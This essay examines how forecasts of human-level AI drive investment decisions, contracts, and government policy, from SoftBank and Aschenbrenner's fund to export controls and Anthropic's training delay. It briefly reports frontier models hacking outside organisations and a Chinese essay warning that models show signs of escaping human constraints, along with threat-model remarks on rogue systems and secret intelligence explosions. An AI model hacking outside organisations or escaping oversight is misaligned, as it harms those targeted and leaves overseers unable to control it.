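Shareholders in AI companies already own part of what the machines will produce. The price they pay for shares depends on when they expect capable machines and how much of the profit they expect to keep, so a forecast of human-level AI can affect investment long before anyone can check it. But investors can also use a forecast to justify a decision they made for other reasons. One way to tell the difference is to ask what they would have done if the forecast date had been much later.

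### Bets that will probably lose money

An investment can be worth making even if it will probably fail. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on AI, with a 10% chance of getting back $2 trillion and a 90% chance of getting nothing. The expected payoff is 10% of $2 trillion, or $200 billion, which is twice the cost.

The date matters because money that arrives later is worth less. If the company could earn 10% a year elsewhere, $2 trillion in ten years is worth only $771 billion today. Competition matters too, because rivals with similar machines can force prices down until customers get most of the benefit. The table gives the expected profit or loss in today's money:

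| Payoff arrives after | Company keeps all of it | Company keeps half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | +$65 billion | −$17 billion |
| 5 years | +$24 billion | −$38 billion |
| 10 years | −$23 billion | −$61 billion |

If the company keeps the whole payoff, the bet is worthwhile as long as the payoff comes within about seven years. If the company keeps half, the bet loses money on average even if the payoff comes after two years. Two investors who agree that the chance of success is 10% can therefore make opposite decisions if they disagree about the timing or the company's share.

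The calculation also assumes that the investor can afford to lose. A company with large profits from other products may survive a failed $100 billion bet. An investor who borrowed the money may have to sell before the payoff arrives, even if the forecast was right.

### SoftBank's Vision Fund

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, gave the singularity as his reason for raising one of the largest investment funds in history. In February 2017 he told a conference that the singularity would happen within 30 years and that this was why he was in a hurry "to aggregate the cash, to invest", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Billionaire Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son plans to invest in singularity* (2017). SoftBank had bought the chip designer Arm the year before and was raising $100 billion for its Vision Fund. ZME Science reported that Saudi Arabia planned to contribute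 $45 billion and SoftBank $25 billion.

Son's forecast does not explain his hurry very well. In GamesBeat's *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son explains why a $100 billion fund isn't enough*, Son called the singularity his biggest long-term thesis and said he had imagined it since he was 19, when he first saw a computer chip. He was about 60 when he raised the fund, so the belief alone can't explain the timing. The fund was also due to close in 2029, long before a singularity in the 2040s could pay its investors.

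The forecast also had limited influence on what the fund bought. The fund put billions of dollars into the office-rental company WeWork and the taxi company Uber. In early 2019 it sold its whole stake in Nvidia, whose chips AI companies later used to train most of the leading models. *This 2010 SoftBank Deck Explains Masayoshi Son's Ruthless Ambition* (Marinova, 2017) quotes a Reuters column that called Son "a one-man bubble-maker", because so much money would push up the prices of already expensive technology companies.

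SoftBank reported a gain of about $37 billion on its Vision Funds for the year to March 2021. The next year it reported a loss of $27 billion, a record at the time, as the threat of rising interest rates hit technology shares, according to Fortune (2024).

Son's later investments follow his forecast more closely. In 2024 he predicted AI 10,000 times as intelligent as people within about ten years. In 2025 SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI and joined it in Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. Son moved his forecast date forward and put more of SoftBank's money into AI, as one would expect if the forecast influenced his investments. But by then ChatGPT had also made AI attractive to investors who had no interest in a singularity.

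### The AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI included the arrival of AGI as a term in a contract. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the contract, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. A 2023 agreement reportedly set a profit test of $100 billion instead, the maximum total profits OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to. The test had little to do with intelligence, but it protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could not end Microsoft's rights by announcing an impressive model unless the model could also earn enough to pay those investors in full.

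In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. The share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, it would have paid Microsoft another $10 billion for each year that verification was delayed.

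The companies removed this conflict in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but OpenAI can now also sell its products through other cloud companies. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer has any effect.

A forecast of AGI influenced the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, since nobody would negotiate over AGI if they thought it was impossible. As AGI came to seem closer, the companies replaced terms that depended on its arrival with calendar dates. Microsoft said it wanted greater predictability, and the companies could probably tolerate a vague condition only while they thought AGI was a long way off.

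### Aschenbrenner's hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built an investment fund on a forecast. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI by about 2027. The same day, he discussed his plans for an investment firm in an interview with Patel (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*). He thought other investors had not yet noticed what was coming, and said that someone who invested before AGI was "priced in" could perhaps make 100 times their money, according to a report quoted in *jeffreycaruso's Shortform*.

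Aschenbrenner's forecast also influenced the type of fund he started. Fortune's *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy* (2025) reports that another investor asked him why he had not started a venture capital fund, the usual way to back young technology companies. He answered that AGI would affect the world economy so much that he needed the largest and most easily traded markets to take full advantage of it.

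Aschenbrenner's forecast also determined what he bought. The computing power used to train the largest models had been roughly tripling each year. He assumed this growth would continue and concluded that AI companies would need enormous data centres, new power plants and more chip factories. By spring 2026 his fund owned shares in bitcoin-mining companies, because they already had sites with large electricity connections. The fund also held options that would pay off if shares in Nvidia, Oracle or Broadcom fell, according to IBTimes UK's *Ex-OpenAI Insider Leopold Aschenbrenner Shorts Nvidia and Oracle*.

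| Period | Fund's return |
|---|---|
| 2025 | +193% |
| January to June 2026 | +439% |
| July to September 2026 | −65% |
| January to September 2026 | +88.5% |

The 2025 figure comes from *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026) and the others from IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). Someone who invested at the start of 2025 still had about 5.5 times their money in September 2026, while someone who joined at the end of June had lost almost two thirds. The fund had grown from about $225 million to more than $45 billion in the meantime, which meant it held far more money during the fall than during the early gains. Protos' *Leopold Aschenbrenner is back to losing money in AI stocks* (2026) cites a description of the result as the largest dollar loss in hedge fund history.

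Borrowing made the fall much worse. At the beginning of July, for every $100 of investors' money, the fund owned $160 of shares and had $100 of bets against other shares, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion*. If the shares it owned fell by 30% and those it had bet against rose by 10%, the fund would lose $48 on the first group and $10 on the second, leaving $42. It would still own $112 of shares, or 2.7 times its remaining money, so another fall of the same percentage would wipe out a larger share of that money.

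Some of the real price changes were larger. Two of the fund's memory-chip holdings, SK Hynix and Kioxia, fell by 55–65%, and some of the software companies it had bet against rose by as much as 50%. At the end of July the fund sold most of its $16 billion of public shares to the investment firm Citadel at a 10% discount. The Daily Upside's *Citadel's Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational's Distressed Book* (2026) reports that one of the fund's main holdings, the data centre company CoreWeave, had risen 47% within about a week of the sale.

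The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* separates Aschenbrenner's forecast from how he invested on it, which seems right. His essay gave reasons to expect demand for chips and electricity, but no reason to think their suppliers' share prices would rise without a large fall along the way. In a November letter, he told investors that many of his predictions had come true, but that "we also learned how wrong we could be", according to Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3*.

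He has since repaid the loans and bought AI shares again. At the end of September his largest disclosed shareholding was $441 million of SharonAI, an Australian computing company whose shares then fell 58% in October, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026). He also writes in his letter that Anthropic could be earning revenue at a rate of $1.2 trillion a year by the end of 2027, while analysts expect full-year revenue of $130 billion. A fast-growing company's revenue for the year is lower than its annualized rate at year-end, but probably not by enough to explain a ninefold difference.

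### Data centres

Much larger sums come from companies that already made money from computing. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their combined spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure equals 2.4% of US GDP, compared with about 1.5% for telecommunications investment at its peak in the late 1990s. The comparison is approximate because the companies' figures include warehouses, offices and buildings abroad.

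Executives defend the spending with a version of the expected-value argument. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. His argument relied partly on the forecast date, as he gave the example of a company that prepared for superintelligence in five years when it was possible in three.

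Pichai also said that Alphabet could use any spare capacity for its other products. Ordinary demand explains a good part of the spending. Oracle, for example, expects revenue of $90 billion in its 2027 financial year, up from $67 billion the year before. Other companies have signed long contracts to supply computing power. But some of the largest customers are OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay partly with money from investors who believe their forecasts. Amazon alone has agreed to supply the two companies with seven gigawatts of computing power.

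This mixture makes it hard to tell how much the forecasts matter. Suppose a company's $100 billion of data centres would bring in $80 billion from existing products whether or not human-level AI arrived. The chance of human-level AI would then need to be worth only $20 billion to justify the rest. In the worst case in the earlier table, half of the $2 trillion payoff after ten years, that chance has an expected value of $39 billion today, so the company would build. Without the forecast, it would still build some data centres, but fewer.

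Wachter and Wachter used the companies' spending to infer how much productivity growth they must expect. In their model, the best amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the $155 billion that the companies spent in 2022 would maintain a stock worth $620 billion. Their actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027 is about $2.45 trillion, enough to expand that stock immediately to 2.7 times its size and then maintain it at that level. For this spending to pay off, productivity in the AI sector has to rise by about the same factor.

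Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* objects that the beliefs companies must hold for their spending to be rational may be false. The companies may also build too much to get ahead of one another. If all five companies each expect to keep half of the gains from AI, at least three will get less than they expect.

### What interest rates reveal

Share prices are a poor guide to whether investors as a whole expect human-level AI. Fast growth would raise profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which make future profits worth less today, and a catastrophe would make shares worthless. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) are easier to interpret. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die. If people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest,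 so real rates should rise in both cases.

Economists often write the link with growth as

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption per person, ρ measures how much people prefer to have things sooner, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A yearly risk of extinction raises the rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

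Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in an online post, when real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong about it.

A third possibility is that investors see a substantial chance of an AI explosion, but that this chance barely affects long-term rates. Suppose they see a 20% chance that, before a 30-year bond is due, AI will either kill everyone or make people so rich that the repayment hardly matters. The bond is then worth 20% less to them. Spread over 30 years, this adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the yield, the yearly return from holding the bond until it is due. Long-term real yields rose by about two points in 2022 because central banks were fighting inflation, so an AI effect of 0.7 points would be hard to notice. But if investors saw the same chance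 within ten years, ten-year yields would rise by about 2.2 points. Low yields are therefore better evidence that investors don't expect an explosion soon than that they don't expect one at all.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looked at how bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released new models. Yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began before the releases, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

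To see whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Using a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, they found changes in ten-year yields as large as the real one less than 1% of the time. After adjusting for the number of bonds they had tested, the figure was about 4%. For a 30-day window it was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard.

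They then divided the releases by whether the median AGI forecast moved earlier or later on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, and showed no clear change around the 13 where it moved later. The simple theory predicts the opposite, since good news about AI should raise expected growth and therefore yields. Taken literally, the theory would imply that after an average release investors expected slower growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely.

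Other explanations seem more plausible. The gains from AI may go mostly to wealthy people who save a lot and buy safe bonds. Or faster growth may make government debt safer, as Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They cite official estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue and its mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth would have the reverse effect, so investors might accept a lower yield.

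Uncertainty can also keep growth expectations from showing up in interest rates. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-term growth averages about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point because people save more when the future is risky. So bond prices give some evidence that investors take AI news seriously, but they don't show what investors expect.

### The share falls of 2026

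AI shares fell heavily in autumn 2026, while AI was improving faster than before. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. According to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026), investors worried that some companies had too much debt and that Democratic victories in the midterm elections would hinder data centre construction. They also feared that AI development would slow, partly because of comments by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

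Forecasts of more powerful AI can lower the price of AI shares. In September Amodei published an essay that, in Protos's summary, predicted AI would take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. On the next trading day, the six AI investments Protos followed opened 5–8% lower. Other reports attributed the fall to investors leaving a crowded market, but it also makes sense if investors expected the warning to lead to restrictions.

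Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* notes that Anthropic's shares fell after the announcement that its model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The company had first sold shares to the public at $83 each, and in the week after their debut on 19 November, the price ranged from $115 to $74. The proof was strong evidence of the model's abilities, but much weaker evidence of how much customers would pay for it.

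In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, Reuters reported, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Microsoft and OpenAI are an example of the circularity. In October 2025 Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, which had just promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If OpenAI ran short of money, Microsoft could lose much of its investment and a very large customer at the same time.

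So far the boom has done little for the wider economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money went on imports. Adding the effects of the stock market boom brought the gain to about 0.6%, but a long fall in share prices could reverse the stock market's contribution. The largest bets depend on AI making the economy much more productive, and Furman called the signs of this "debatable and not large".

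## How such forecasts move governments and company policy

Governments have funded AI research for almost as long as the field has existed. They began partly because of forecasts about what machines would soon do, and the failure of those forecasts sometimes contributed to decisions to stop funding it.

### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council received so many applications for AI projects that its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked an outsider, the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, for an independent opinion. Lighthill, who was known for his work on fluids, spent two months reading about the field and consulting researchers, including I. J. Good and Donald Michie. The council published his survey with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

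Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. The first, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at specific jobs, such as reading handwriting. The second used computers to model the brain and nervous system. The third, a "bridge" between the other two, was mostly robots that imitated human abilities without doing useful work. He found respectable progress in automation and brain modelling, though less than people had expected. The bridge work had disappointed even more, and he doubted that anyone had given good reasons for doing it.

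Lighthill's evidence included forecasts from scientists, who had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He compared such claims with what earlier researchers had promised and delivered, and advised scepticism, which proved correct for both dates.

British academics and the council then lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Geoffrey Hinton was working on neural networks as a doctoral student in Edinburgh at the time. His work was close to the brain modelling that Lighthill supported, but he later struggled to find funding in Britain and moved to the United States.

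John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied to Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He objected that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main work, the study of problem solving in general, whether by brains or machines. This doesn't make the failed forecasts any more accurate, but it is a good objection to cutting the funding, because research can be worth paying for even if the researchers are wrong about when it will succeed.

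### Japan's Fifth Generation and the replies to it

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors and then chips. The new machines were meant to use many processors at once to reason logically from large stores of knowledge. People would be able to talk to them, show them pictures and have them translate.

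The plan alarmed other governments. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck urged Americans to respond. The same year, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative. Britain started the Alvey Programme, which brought AI back under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

| Programme | Approximate budget | Promised | Result |
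|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | $400 million | Computers that reason, converse and translate | Working parallel computers that industry did not want |
| Alvey, from 1983 | £350 million, partly from industry | A competitive British computer industry | Good research, little commercial success |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | $1 billion | A driverless vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a battle planner | Prototypes and useful components, but no general machine intelligence |

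Andrew Pollack reported in *The New York Times* in 1992 that the Japanese government was offering the Fifth Generation software free to anyone. The project had produced machines with hundreds of processors, but ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few customers needed special hardware for logic. In the United States, DARPA's driverless vehicle could follow a test road slowly, and new managers at DARPA cut the agency's AI spending in the late 1980s. DARPA officials later claimed that one AI tool, which planned military transport in the 1991 Gulf War, had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI.

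The Japanese forecast prompted American and British spending even though it turned out to be wrong. Even a modest chance of falling behind seemed to justify a large programme, so officials did not have to believe that Japan would succeed. This makes race arguments hard to refute with evidence about a rival's actual progress.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the same argument in November 2024. The first of its annual recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That definition is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. The commission also proposed long government contracts for AI and data centre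 companies, and top priority for AI in military procurement.

Critics replied that the commission had given little evidence that China's government was in such a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, objected that an American project could provoke the contest it was meant to win. Rivals would notice the enormous data centres and would have a strong reason to sabotage them if they believed the first superintelligence would give its owner lasting control.

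A year after the commission's proposal, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025). Its goal differed from the commission's. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a plan for the Department of Energy to combine supercomputers, scientific data and AI in a platform for running experiments. Scientists could use it even if nobody ever built AGI, so the plan depends much less on a forecast.

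Trump adopted the language of an AI race. Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI* reports that when asked in September 2026 whether AI might cause human extinction, he said he was not worried about that but was worried about losing to China, and put the American lead at about a year. Later that month he told the United Nations that whoever wins AI "wins", and rejected any global scheme to control it. RedState's *Trump* (2026) also quotes his announcement that the US government would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake.

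Trump then signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to use the new name, and in October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, as RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. The official term covers every AI system, so by this usage superintelligence already exists. Members of Congress have proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses the word in something like its older sense.

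Interfax-Ukraine reported that in November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, Trump said Americans had "just invented" SI and he would not let any global regulation restrain it, though he acknowledged that it had some bad elements that needed care. But on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's short record of the meeting gives few further details.

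The value of a one-year lead in AI depends on the forecast. If AI is about to take over AI research, the leader could move very far ahead in that year. If businesses need decades to adopt AI, a rival that copies each model a year later loses little, and the country that uses the technology best will gain more than the one that invents it first.

### China's applications and the *Qiushi* essay

China's published plans mostly fit the second possibility. In August 2025 the State Council issued an "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The policy set targets of more than 70% penetration for intelligent devices and software agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no date for AGI.

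Chinese officials have also become more open about the dangers. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Beijing gave equal weight to development and security and wanted to prevent AI from "getting out of control". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) adds that the authorities had just released a new version of their AI safety framework.

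An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further on 16 November. Its author, writing as Qing Yuan, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop unintended goals and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But jacquesthibs points out that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and that others think the essay gives the journal's view without signalling a change of policy.

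Much of the essay is about unequal access to AI, and it does not recommend slowing down. It cites a World Bank estimate that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models, and it criticises export controls and small clubs of countries that bypass the UN. These concerns help to explain why Chinese commentators could share some American fears and still reject American proposals. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, the state-owned *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly.

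State policy also does not reliably show what individual Chinese companies want. The AI company Zhipu, for example, hopes that its next model will be "fully self-training". The commission's account of a race may therefore fit some Chinese laboratories better than it fits the government.

### Export controls and secrecy

Some policies try to keep powerful AI from spreading before it exists. In February 2025 Amodei argued for stricter limits on selling advanced chips to China because, he said, companies were trying to build the equivalent of a country of 10 million people, all as able as Nobel Prize winners (Schneider, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*). He thought this could come as early as 2026. According to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he wanted export controls to give the United States a two-year lead, part of which it could use to make the systems safe. He feared that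 neither country would be able to slow down if they were level.

The two-year lead did not appear. Trump loosened the controls in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in November 2026 Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Nobody can say how large the lead would have been with stricter controls or none.

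OpenAI used a similar forecast to justify secrecy. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it published almost nothing about the model's design or training data. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the company had been wrong to be open earlier, because sharing the technology made no sense if AGI was going to be "unbelievably potent". He expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years, but it is still disputed, and OpenAI itself released models for anyone to download in August 2025. The Verge's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* reports that Sutskever also admitted that competition was a more pressing reason than safety at the time. The forecast therefore supported a decision that OpenAI already had commercial reasons to make.

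### Von der Leyen's forecast

In a May 2025 speech about the European Union's budget, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that officials now expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. She said that when they negotiated the current budget, they had expected this only around 2050.

That November, dozens of scientists asked her to withdraw the statement. When asked for its evidence, the Commission had pointed to remarks by the heads of AI companies, including Amodei, Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The scientists objected that these were marketing claims from people with a financial interest in them, and that a public official should not repeat them as expert knowledge.

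Her forecast that AI would "approach human reasoning" is too vague to score properly. By the end of 2026 an AI had helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though leading models still made mistakes counting coffee mugs. Her forecast therefore looks considerably better than her critics expected, at least for mathematics. Their complaint about the evidence was still reasonable. Company leaders know things that outsiders do not, but the Commission could have weighed their claims against surveys of researchers, which gave much later dates.

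Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget, and that argument hardly depends on 2026 being right. If officials had brought their forecast forward by 24 years within a single budget period, they had good reason not to fix spending plans seven years in advance.

### Policies for two different futures

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, sets out the main alternative to planning for superintelligence. They expect AI to take decades to spread and doubt that AGI is a milestone. They think governments should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, if criminals can use AI to find flaws in software, defenders should use it to find and repair them first. They would leave most regulation to the agencies that already oversee medicine, finance or transport, and would help schools, companies and public offices adopt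 AI. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands, because such policies are hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, concentrate power, and leave everyone exposed if one of the few protected systems fails.

Someone who expects superintelligence within a year or two has good reasons to disagree. Resilience usually comes from learning from accidents, and the first serious accident with a superintelligence could be the last. Agencies for separate industries would also struggle with a single system that changed all of them at once. The two views lead to different judgments of most policies:

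| Measure | If superintelligence is near | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Pause frontier training | Gives researchers time to make systems safe | Delays useful products |
| License the largest developers | Lets governments block a dangerous model | May protect big companies from competitors |
| Keep models secret | Slows the spread of dangerous abilities | Concentrates power |
| Require incident reports and outside evaluators | Gives warning of an explosion inside a company | Shows regulators which harms are real |
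| Strengthen cyber and biological defences | Limits what a rogue system can do | Limits what criminals can do |
| Help ordinary users adopt AI | Spreads some benefits but leaves the main risk | Determines how much people gain |

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides supported transparency, auditing and reporting, and wanted governments to get better at tracking AI development. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

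In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommend that governments prepare to slow automated AI research without assuming they will have to. They call such measures "low-regret" because they have few downsides if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. A June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains some measures of this kind. It directs officials to look for grant money for tools that find software vulnerabilities and to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

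The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, combines low-regret measures with stronger ones. It would require safety plans and incident reports, create an emergency power to shut systems down, and limit licensing to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. It would also permanently override state laws on the subject. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, worries that if the federal official in charge chose not to enforce the rules, no state could step in. The bill could therefore leave the public less protected even though it contains measures that suit both forecasts.

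### Calls to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. In October 2025 the institute published a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did people from both ends of American politics. Because the proposed ban had conditions instead of a fixed period, a failed forecast would not end it, but the statement did not specify who would decide when the conditions had been met.

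In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the companies made a more limited request. Their letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which was easier to support than a pause because companies could sign it without giving anything up.

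Some later appeals have relied on very short deadlines. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, and in the same post Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Later that month Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that the next year would matter greatly. Hinton had warned that Congress had "maybe a year" to act. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by demanding a pause before 2027 and a ban on superintelligence.

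On 12 November several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal. Their complaint cites warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

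These warnings make it hard for the companies to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger. But a forecast that future systems may be catastrophic does not prove that a company is breaking the law today. If courts treated such warnings as admissions of guilt, executives would have a reason to stop giving them, and the public would lose information it needs.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

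On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company would use the time to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. It also moved technical staff to this work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

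Anthropic's announcement that it would delay training its latest model followed months of incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations, and that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns. Amodei said that no incident had caused Anthropic's delay. He was acting partly on a forecast that AI may soon be able to build its successors without people.

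Amodei called the six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

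Both can be right, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's position in the race and Lifland was describing the progress of AI. Anthropic paused one training run, but its researchers kept working with their existing models. They can use any better methods they find before January in the delayed run, which recovers much of the lost time.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. This is shorter than six weeks, but it applies directly to the feedback loop. If the rule stayed in force throughout an intelligence explosion, Lifland's team expects it to delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The second delay is longer because the wait applies again to each new generation of models. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait 60 to 90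 days. If the law began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, the team estimates that it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Outsiders cannot easily check either commitment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the securities filing for its stock market debut, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

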